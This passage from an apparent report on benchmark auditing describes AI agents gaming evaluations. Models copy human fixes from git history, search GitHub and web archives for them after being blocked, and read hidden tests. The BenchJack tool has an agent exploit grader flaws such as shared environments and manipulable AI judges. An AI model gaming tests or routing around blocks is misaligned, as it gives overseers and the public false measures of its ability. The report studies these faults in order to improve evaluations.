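Model developers have reason to report faults of this kind, since a broken task lowers their scores, and to expose a competitor's entry that ranks above theirs. They have less reason to report a fault that raises everyone's score by about the same amount. Such a fault would still mislead the public about what AI systems can do, and finding it may depend on people who have no entry on the leaderboard.

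### BenchJack and automatic audits

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried to automate the search for such faults with a tool called BenchJack. It directs an AI coding agent to inspect a benchmark and then get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores an attempt, including each point where material from the system under test reaches the grader. It then searches the code for eight classes of flaw, with help from conventional programs that scan for risky commands. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure.

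The team derived the eight classes from earlier cases of reward hacking:

| Class of flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can affect the grading |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solutions |
| Execution of untrusted input | The grader runs material supplied by the agent as if it were part of its own program |
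| Manipulable AI judge | Text in an answer can influence the language model that grades it |
| Weak text matching | The grader accepts answers that merely contain the right words |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader awards points without checking the work properly |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader believes test results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require |

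BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten well-known benchmarks. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task did nearly all the damage. Isolation failures, for instance, were comparatively rare, but just one could expose a whole benchmark. The weakness may be in the environment that all the tasks share, which helps explain how a benchmark can pass a careful review of its individual tasks and still be easy to game.

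The researchers then had a second AI agent repair each benchmark and reran BenchJack on the repaired version. The percentages below are the shares of tasks BenchJack could pass without doing them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original | After one round of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Using websites | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | Mixed tasks | 33% | 15% |
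| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing software | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | Managing computer networks | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | Building machine-learning models | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | Long programming projects | 100% | 100% |

The repairs nearly always stopped the original exploit, but on six of the ten benchmarks BenchJack found another that worked on most of the tasks. Repairs held mainly when the agent could not control the source of the grader's evidence. On Terminal-Bench the agent fully controlled the container in which the tests later ran. Wang and colleagues concluded that code changes could not fix this and that the tests would have to run in a separate, freshly built container. (They describe Terminal-Bench as having 89 tasks but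 give detailed results for 241, so their figures seem to include the older version.) On the four benchmarks with the best initial designs, three rounds of repair brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10%, and on WebArena and OSWorld it reached zero.

The exploits are strong evidence because they are easy to verify. If a program that does none of the work gets full marks from the official harness, the harness is at fault. To keep the demonstration fair, the researchers did not allow the exploit to alter the benchmark before the run, and they limited it to information and actions available to a model during a normal attempt. In a second request, they asked the coding agent to check that the exploit had followed these rules.

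BenchJack confirmed only some of the 219 flaws. It built one working exploit for each benchmark, using the most serious flaws, and recorded the rest as detected but not confirmed. Some of those may be impossible to exploit. According to the instructions for a simplified version of the tool, which runs inside ordinary coding assistants, users should check each result from the conventional scanning programs by reading the surrounding code. The instructions include a warning that false alarms are possible, particularly for weak text matching and manipulable AI judges, and that missed flaws are certain. The researchers add that this version can invent flaws. They give no rate of false alarms for either version, so a benchmark's owner can't tell in advance how many hours an expert will need to check a list of findings.

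It is also unclear how much these flaws have distorted published scores. Wang and colleagues did not show that leading models use the exploits during normal evaluations, and they acknowledge that some would be hard for a model to devise. A benchmark that BenchJack can defeat completely may still have correctly ranked agents that did not cheat, but a high score on it no longer proves that the agent did the work.

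BenchJack would not have caught OB-1 or Pilot, because its rules exclude cheating through the scaffold, and both companies had built their agents' advantages into the scaffold. Monk Z found OB-1's recordings by examining the product, and Stein's team found Pilot's use of the tests by examining trajectories. Each method would have missed some of what the others found. People can still submit dishonest entries to a benchmark with a secure harness, and reading the software of honest entries will not reveal that a harness is easy to fool.

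In all of these cases, AI did much of the reading that would once have taken a specialist days or weeks. People still chose what to examine and which behaviour to count as a violation, and the maintainers had to hear the developers' explanations and decide what to do about their entries. These decisions take less time than reading 600,000 lines of code, but they require at least as much knowledge of the field, and a mistaken accusation could seriously harm a small company.

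Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes into a list of 30 questions for benchmark designers, and some of the useful checks need no AI. One of the simplest checks is to submit an agent that returns nothing. If it scores above zero on any task, the grader is faulty. A designer can do this before release. But somebody has to go through the full list again for each new benchmark and each revision, so Wang and colleagues built BenchJack.

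The tool is free to download, but users must pay for the coding agent it directs, which the researchers say can be expensive for large benchmarks. Their paper names no funder. In the terms of the volunteer's dilemma, automation reduces the labour in c but adds a computing bill. A benchmark's owner could budget for that bill as part of a release. An outside auditor must find both the money and the time, and can expect in return only the kind of recognition that Monk Z and Stein's team received.

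## SWE-bench: from a public bug report to audits by AI companies

AI companies have the money and computing power that outside auditors usually lack. Several have used some of both to audit SWE-bench, a family of software repair benchmarks that developers have widely used to measure progress in coding. Individuals have examined the same benchmarks without being asked, so we can compare what each group found and how much of it others could verify.

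### Hidden tests and a paid review

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original SWE-bench from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss its faults. Each of the 2,294 problems pairs an issue, which is a user's description of something that needed fixing, with the human-written repair that the project accepted. An AI system gets the issue and the code from just before the repair, but does not see the tests used to grade its work.

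Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular repair, so the tests can reject a different repair that works equally well. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue in which a user complains that a library ignores a setting called "copy". To pass, a system must make the library print a warning in the exact words the project's programmers chose in a discussion that the system is not given.

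OpenAI used SWE-bench to help measure how autonomous, and so how risky, its models were becoming. Unfair tests made the models look less capable than they were, so the company had 93 professional developers review 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Each developer first had to pass a qualifying test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers rated each problem, and OpenAI discarded the 68.3% in which at least one of them saw a serious fault. In August 2024 it released 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified. The best score for its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

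OpenAI also published all the developers' ratings, so anyone could dispute them. In its acknowledgements, OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the faults.

The developers' main task was to judge whether the issues were clear and the tests fair. The container in which an AI system worked revealed the answer, but OpenAI did not ask the developers about that possibility.

### The repair in the git history

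Programmers use a tool called git to keep every version of a project. SWE-bench's set-up script copied a project with its whole history, reset the files to the version before the repair and removed the link to GitHub. Resetting did not delete the later versions, so an agent could list them with a single command, `git log --all`, find the human repair and copy it.

In a 2025 blog post, an engineer at Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, described shrinking SWE-bench's containers to make the benchmark faster to run. Git history took up 291 of the 330 megabytes specific to one task. In a side note, the engineer warned that a model could cheat by reading later versions of the code in that history, but thought this unlikely with the models of the time. The engineer left the history in place because Epoch's containers were supposed to be identical to the official ones.

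In September 2025 a researcher at Meta reported on SWE-bench's public bug tracker that agents were finding fixes in the code's later history. While working on a bug in a testing library, one agent noted that later versions had already fixed it and decided to apply the same fix. In reply, members of the SWE-bench team called the leak "simply a classic bug" in an online discussion. The code they had written to hide the later history had missed some of it.

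The team repaired the containers and said the loophole had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. A critic pointed out that the team had also called its search quick and preliminary, and had no automatic way to check old trajectories. The team may have been right, but it had not counted the affected runs to confirm this.

OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators introduced the containers in August 2024. If the set-up script worked the same way from the beginning, the loophole was open for about 13 months. The team said that only recent models had started to use it, which would explain why people who read many earlier trajectories missed it.

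Outsiders could check the team's estimate because SWE-bench published agents' trajectories, although readers had to download them from cloud storage. Stein's team later used its Meerkat tool to recount the git-history cases.

### The same loophole on SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, adopted it for a dashboard meant to inform discussions of AI safety, and explains why in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Someone reported in 2025 that SWE-bench Pro also had the git-history loophole, but it was still open in spring 2026.

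Poolside, which makes AI models for coding, found a model cheating on SWE-bench Pro during training. Over one weekend, the model's score jumped by 20% to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, so the company's evaluation staff suspected reward hacking. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the model had been reading fixes in the git history. The company removed the later versions, but agents then looked for the fixes on GitHub and, after the company blocked GitHub, in web archives and on software download sites. Blocking the internet altogether was impractical because many benchmarks need it. Telling the model not to copy solutions reduced the cheating but did not end it.

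Poolside sent its repairs to Scale AI and to the maintainers of another benchmark with the same flaw. Anyone can inspect those changes, and Adams and colleagues praise the maintainers for responding quickly. Poolside had an interest in the outcome because the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) presents its models' scores on SWE-bench Pro as evidence that they are competitive. But the company could have advertised the 64% and instead explained why it was false.

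Datacurve, a start-up that sells coding data to AI developers, found the loophole while promoting a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve reviewed a sample of attempts at SWE-bench Pro and attributed about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Claude Opus 4.6's to copying from the history. It found no cases for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 and put Google's Gemini models at around 1%. A summary of a conference talk on the work by AI Engineer (2026) treats the percentages more cautiously, as attempts to use the history that may not all have succeeded, and notes that the talk gave no exact denominators.

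Datacurve reported the problem on SWE-bench Pro's public bug tracker. It also published DeepSWE's tasks, grading code and reference solutions, which it says are for human and AI reviewers. One reader opened the attempts at the task with the worst results, saw that every model had failed every time, and found that at least two of them had been unable to connect to a web browser. Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself* reports that Datacurve later retracted its scores because its testers had leaked answers to a model in the same way.

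### Cursor's 63% and the smaller fall in scores

Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool and has its own model, Composer 2.5, audited attempts at SWE-bench Pro. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI agent read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without telling the agent which attempts had passed. The agent judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of all trajectories, Opus found the accepted repair or the corrected file online, and in 9% it searched the git history.

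Jain then ran the benchmark again with the history removed and internet access blocked, except to a list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. In the first run it passed about 637 tasks, and roughly 400 of those passes (63%) involved a retrieved fix. In the stricter run it passed about 534, or 103 fewer, so it apparently did not need to copy the answer on most of the tasks where it had done so.

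The 14-point fall is therefore a better estimate of how much the score overstated the model's ability. It is still approximate, because blocking the internet also stops an agent from reading documentation, as a programmer would. Datacurve attributed a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes to the git history, yet in Jain's test that model lost less than one point when the history was removed. The model may have copied fixes it could have written itself, or it may have copied less in Cursor's set-up, since Jain found that the instructions given to a model changed how often it tried to copy.

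Cursor's Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points, more than any other model in the comparison. This makes the study more credible, because a company has little reason to invent a result that embarrasses its own product. However, Jain also uses the findings to argue for tests built from private code, such as Cursor's CursorBench, which outsiders can't inspect in the same way.

Jain's post includes the scores and a few of the commands the models used, but not the 731 trajectories, the instructions given to the auditing agent, or the agent's error rate. Another laboratory could pay to repeat the sealed run, but it would need the original trajectories to recheck the 63%.

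The SWE-bench team had repaired its containers before Jain's study and did more cleaning in early 2026, but Cursor's downloaded copies predated the repair. Epoch AI's results and methods page, *SWE-bench Verified*, says that Epoch now deletes the later history itself and allows no network access. A public correction helps only those who update their copies or know to make the change themselves.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

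In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, the tests for one task, which involved a tool that draws diagrams of programs, loaded a function called `get_annotation`. That name appeared nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

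News of such an audit easily turns into a claim that most of SWE-bench Verified is broken. But OpenAI did not choose the 138 problems at random. It chose those that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model fail, so OpenAI was looking where such tests were most likely to be. If f is the share of faulty problems among the other 362, the share in the whole benchmark is

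(82 + 362f) / 500.

If none of the problems that o3 solved reliably are faulty, 16.4% of all the problems are. That share rises to 20% if 5% of the reliably solved problems are faulty, and to about 24% if 10% are. It reaches 59.4% only if they are faulty as often as the problems o3 did not solve reliably.

Even 16.4% is above Epoch's earlier estimate of 5–10%. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), published two weeks after OpenAI's audit, includes a small check that suggests a lower rate. Maintainers of the original projects reviewed 31 AI-written repairs for 27 issues and found only one issue where the automatic grader had rejected valid work. The two results are compatible because METR's figure depends on which repairs the AI systems happened to write. For example, a test that requires an arbitrary name will not wrongly reject a repair that happens to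 use that name.

A sample of failures is also little help in finding tests that are too easy. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that SWE-bench's tests often pass code that does not resolve the issue. In METR's main study, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them. They rejected many that passed the tests, sometimes for poor code quality. But they also approved only 68% of a set of human-written fixes that the projects had actually accepted, so expert judgement is itself an uncertain standard.

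OpenAI's second complaint was that models had seen the answers in training. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible, and in one case the model's written reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each task. All three could reproduce the human-written fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Outsiders had raised the same suspicion eight months earlier, when *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) found that leading models, given only the text of an issue, could name the file that needed changing up to 76% of the time.

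OpenAI could go further because it could read GPT-5.2's reasoning and hire several engineers for each problem. However, it released less than it did in 2024. The February post names a few tasks and shows some of the conversations, but it doesn't list the 82 faulty problems, so readers can't check the main result or exclude those problems.

### SWE-bench Pro, recommended and retracted

OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead. The next day, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* urged them not to. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from Claude, and linked to the full results. The most common fault was that tests barely checked what the task asked for. For example, one task was to let people register on a web forum without an email address, but both of its tests registered a user with one. Another task's tests required the program to give a wrong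 answer, treating "3 is not in the list" as false when the list did not contain 3.

In July, more than four months later, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated these under the supervision of a researcher, who judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this group judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

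This figure is much closer to an error rate for the whole benchmark than the 59.4% was, because the filter covered every task. It may still be too low, since the engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. It also combines faults that lower scores with faults that raise them. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. The best model had scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least about 75 broken tasks, through lax tests, lucky guesses or answers it had already seen.

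OpenAI again did not list the broken tasks. Its estimate has some independent support from a commenter on the LessWrong post, who had audited the whole benchmark and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two counts fall to about 23% and 25% if we exclude the tasks its reviewers faulted mainly for lax tests, which a model can still pass. The commenter had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

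### OpenZeppelin's review of EVMbench

An outside company has also reviewed one of OpenAI's own benchmarks. On 18 February 2026, OpenAI released EVMbench, built with the investment firm Paradigm, to test whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain. It contains 120 flaws taken from 40 earlier security audits. OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells such audits, published an unrequested review of EVMbench 12 days later.

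Its researchers focused on the most recent material, which the models were least likely to have seen in training. They concluded that four flaws the benchmark rated as highly serious did not exist. One supposedly let an attacker drain money by making a subtraction go below zero and wrap round to an enormous number. This was possible in older versions of the contract's programming language, but the version used here cancels the transaction instead. An AI agent that correctly ignored the supposed flaw would lose marks.

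OpenZeppelin explained its reasoning for all four and named the contracts and functions involved, so a programmer who knows the language can check each claim in an afternoon without trusting the company. Being able to check matters because OpenZeppelin has plenty to gain. It recommends that experienced security researchers review such benchmarks before release, which is the kind of expertise it sells, and it ends by announcing that it is working on its own AI security tools.

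### The case for and against interested auditors

Each company paid for its own audit. They differed widely in how much they gave other people to check.

| Auditor and benchmark | What the auditor sells | What it released | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | AI models and coding agents | Method, totals, a few tasks and conversations | METR's small sample, on a related question |
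| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | AI models and coding agents | Method and totals | A LessWrong commenter's audit found a similar rate |
| Cursor, SWE-bench Pro | A coding tool and its own model | Scores and sample commands | Others confirmed the loophole, but not the 63% |
| Datacurve, SWE-bench Pro | Coding data | Percentages and a public bug report | AI Engineer questioned what the percentages measure |
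| Poolside, SWE-bench Pro | Coding models | Repairs and extracts from trajectories | Scale AI worked with Poolside on the repairs |
| OpenZeppelin, EVMbench | Security audits | Full reasoning for four disputed flaws | None known |

The main argument for letting companies with a stake in the results do this work is scale. OpenAI's two audits in 2026 required more than 2,200 reviews by engineers, counting five or six per task. Volunteers seem unlikely to do that much work for a benchmark they don't own. Companies can also see things that outsiders can't, such as a sudden jump in the middle of a training run. And their interests sometimes match the public's. OpenAI wanted to remove unfair tests partly because it used the scores to judge whether its models were dangerous, and a score that is too low can make a dangerous model look safe as well as hurt the company commercially.

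But a company chooses what to examine. In February OpenAI examined the problems its own model had failed, which is where a developer would look to learn why its scores had stalled. Its July audit was broader and also counted tests that were too easy. Cursor chose another company's model for its detailed review of trajectories, although it ran its own model through the sealed test. OpenAI, Cursor and Datacurve all found fault with a public benchmark and then argued for a kind of test they were building themselves. They may all be right, since public answers do leak. But if the field moves to private tests, people like the LessWrong author won't be able to inspect them.

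It is harder to judge why OpenAI dropped the benchmarks when it did. It dropped SWE-bench Verified when progress on it had slowed, and SWE-bench Pro after rivals had used it in their marketing. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, notes that Anthropic had cited a score of 77.8% for its Claude Mythos Preview and Z.AI had claimed first place with GLM-5.1. This does not show that OpenAI timed its retraction to hurt them. OpenAI's own earlier advice had helped to promote SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions. Whatever OpenAI's motive, customers and policymakers relied on the scores for months after an individual had published reasons not to.

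The companies were also free to say nothing, but Poolside and Z.AI both published their embarrassing discoveries. According to Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a blog post about a later version of the benchmark, Z.AI disclosed that its GLM-5.2 model had learned during training to read protected files and hidden tests. Nobody knows how many other companies noticed a similar jump in their scores and kept the results.

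Requiring auditors to publish their evidence would answer some of these objections, even if the auditors had a stake in the results. OpenZeppelin's commercial motives hardly matter to a reader who can follow its argument line by line, but OpenAI's matter more because readers have to trust its totals. Some evidence, such as a model's full reasoning, may be commercially sensitive, but an auditor could easily publish the names of 82 faulty problems in a public benchmark.

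## OpenAI's mathematical results: asking mathematicians to check hundreds of proofs

To check a new mathematical proof, somebody has to follow the argument, because there is no answer key. The auditors of SWE-bench had a key for each problem, although it could be faulty. Between October 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI's claims in mathematics grew from a post about ten problems to a release of 722 manuscripts, and outside mathematicians had to assess the value of much of it. This case concerns overstated and unchecked claims, and nobody has shown that OpenAI or its models gamed anything. It also shows how a growing number of claims affects specialists' goodwill.

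### Ten Erdős problems and one checked proof

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that tracks which remain open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". He later deleted the post, but Olson (2025) quotes it in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom marks a problem "open" when he does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

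Bloom could correct the claim right away because he had written the list and knew what the label meant. The researchers admitted their mistake. GPT-5 had found old results, which was still useful because searching a scattered literature takes mathematicians a lot of time.

In May 2026 OpenAI took more care with a bigger claim. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved his conjectured answer. Outside mathematicians checked the proof before the company released it, and they also wrote a companion paper. Noga Alon of Princeton called the proof a "spectacular solution", according to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI paid the checkers. If it did not, they did the company a favour, which is reasonable to ask for one remarkable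 proof but not for hundreds.

By then many mathematicians wanted rules for such announcements. On 2 June more than 150 of them backed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, with recommendations for researchers, institutions, governments and industry. They warned that AI developers have a commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do and publish "on market timelines", according to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*. They also feared plausible but wrong proofs that would be hard to check. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven, complained to Scientific American that companies often keep key details private. Google DeepMind, for example, took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, a system that had solved three hard competition problems.

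### The release of 6 October 2026

In September OpenAI announced that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on GitHub, grouped into 372 families. Each family may include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, a version of the proof that a computer can check step by step.

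The number of attempts affects how far to trust the results that have not been formalised in Lean. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi reports that the prompt told the model to present a full solution even if a problem was "open". A model told to do this may write a convincing but wrong proof when it cannot find a right one. If one attempt in a hundred ended this way and got past OpenAI's screening, there would be 40 wrong results. Lean would expose a wrong proof, so all 40 would be among the roughly 216 families without a formalisation, and nearly a fifth of those would be wrong. The one-in-a-hundred rate is only an illustration, but readers have no measured rate to use instead. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve.

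OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. All three came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that one error had spread to three manuscripts and suspects that people will find more.

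News reports differ on who found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits unnamed experts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, which draws on Retraction Watch, also says the company identified the error. OpenAI's version is more likely, because the company repaired 14 other manuscripts within a day, which suggests its staff were already reviewing the collection. If so, the withdrawals aren't evidence that unpaid checking works, and the staff could have done the same review before publication.

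Mathematicians who started reading found the quality uneven. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. His remark suggests that mathematicians read many of the manuscripts only because OpenAI had published them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at gave better credit to other researchers. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

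### How many hours a full check would take

Nobody has published an estimate of the work involved, but a rough one is possible. Aczel and colleagues assumed six hours per review across all of science. Checking a proof of a long-open problem line by line takes longer. An earlier batch of ten OpenAI results, released in August 2026, filled a manuscript of 249 pages, according to Quartz (2026), or about 25 pages per result. A specialist might need a 40-hour week for an argument of that length. If m is the number of manuscripts, r the number of referees for each and h the hours that each referee spends, the total is

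H = m × r × h.

The table assumes two referees per manuscript and a working year of 1,700 hours. The last row covers only main results without a Lean formalisation and assumes one main result per family.

| What referees check | Manuscripts | Hours per referee | Total hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at the average rate for science | 722 | 6 | 8,664 | 5 |
| Everything, at a week per referee | 722 | 40 | 57,760 | 34 |
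| Main results without Lean, at a week per referee | 216 | 40 | 17,280 | 10 |

The 40-hour figure is a guess, since a clear paper might take a day to check and an obscure one a month. Checking also takes far longer than producing the results did. At three hours per family, the model used the equivalent of about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro on its successes. At the higher rate, each of those hours creates about 52 hours of work for referees.

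Even 57,760 hours is less than 0.05% of the time that reviewers across science gave in 2020. But very few people can judge any particular manuscript. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 close to his field, number theory. He considered only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the list of abstracts, which is about 40 pages long.

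Experts will compete to examine a claim about a famous conjecture, so the volunteer's dilemma hardly applies to it. But the 300th manuscript on the list may have only a handful of qualified readers, who would gain little from checking it.

### What a Lean proof settles

To formalise a result, a person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof as code. Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions, theorems already proved and a few basic axioms. The word "sorry" marks a step left unproved. Quartz reports that OpenAI's ten August results contained no such steps. A referee who has a complete Lean proof no longer needs to check each step for errors.

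Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the developer announced. For instance, Lean's natural numbers start at zero and subtraction stops there, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a true statement about them. If the writer overlooks such a convention, Lean can accept a valid proof of something nobody meant to claim. But comparing a statement and its definitions with the announcement usually takes much less time than checking the whole proof.

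A formal proof may also differ from the argument in the paper, as happened with OpenAI's best-known result. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that on 8 September the company said its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point where some quantity becomes infinite. OpenAI said its model had proved that it can. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The model took about 88 hours to find the proof, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

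On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study showing that the Lean code does not match the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

If Hansen is right, the problem is probably solved, but the proof the computer checked is not the one in the paper. Mathematicians who spent September working through the paper were studying an argument that no computer had checked. Anyone who wants to understand the verified proof has to extract it from the code. The Clay Institute has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, and the institute's rules require long deliberation.

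Lean does not check whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented the August results as solving long-standing problems or making substantial progress on them. The company also said at first that the problems behind the main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, experts said that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit.

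One of these concerned how tightly balls can fit into a box in a thousand or more dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising it. The other, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration. OpenAI corrected its announcement and said that it met the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. All ten results had passed Lean, but it took people who knew the recent literature to notice the missing credit.

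### Advice from an unpaid group

The Navier–Stokes announcement damaged relations further. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Twenty-five leading mathematicians then published an open letter. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, they complained that companies rushed to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or credit earlier work. More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter.

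OpenAI responded by asking several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members accept no payment for the work and have no say in any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that, apart from confidentiality requirements, the members have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public.

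On 29 September, after more than 600 mathematicians had answered a survey, AGMAI published its advice in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, then gives recommendations for companies that continue. One is that a mathematician who fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it should publish it in the usual way, with peer review and talks. Meta seems to have done something close to this. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), Meta said that mathematicians using its Muse Spark model through an ordinary chat window had co-authored six papers.

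AGMAI asks much more of the company when nobody yet understands the results. OpenAI consulted the group before the October release but followed only part of its advice.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, while it looks for alternatives |
| Give the model's name, prompts, time and estimated cost for each result | An unnamed model and an average computing time, without the prompt or time for each problem |
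| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for ten of the 372 families |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible, and state which are formalised | About 42% of main results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | A total of about 4,000 attempts |
| Pay for the work of understanding the results, through existing non-profits | A promise of workshops, conferences and special programmes, without dates |

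The missing prompts matter because OpenAI also claims that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and a referee can't tell from a correct proof how much help the model had. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

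The same article describes the results as "confirmed" by the advisory group, but AGMAI had said that its involvement was not an endorsement and that the mathematical community still had to examine the results. Unpaid advisers run the risk that readers will take their names as a guarantee of work the advisers have not checked.

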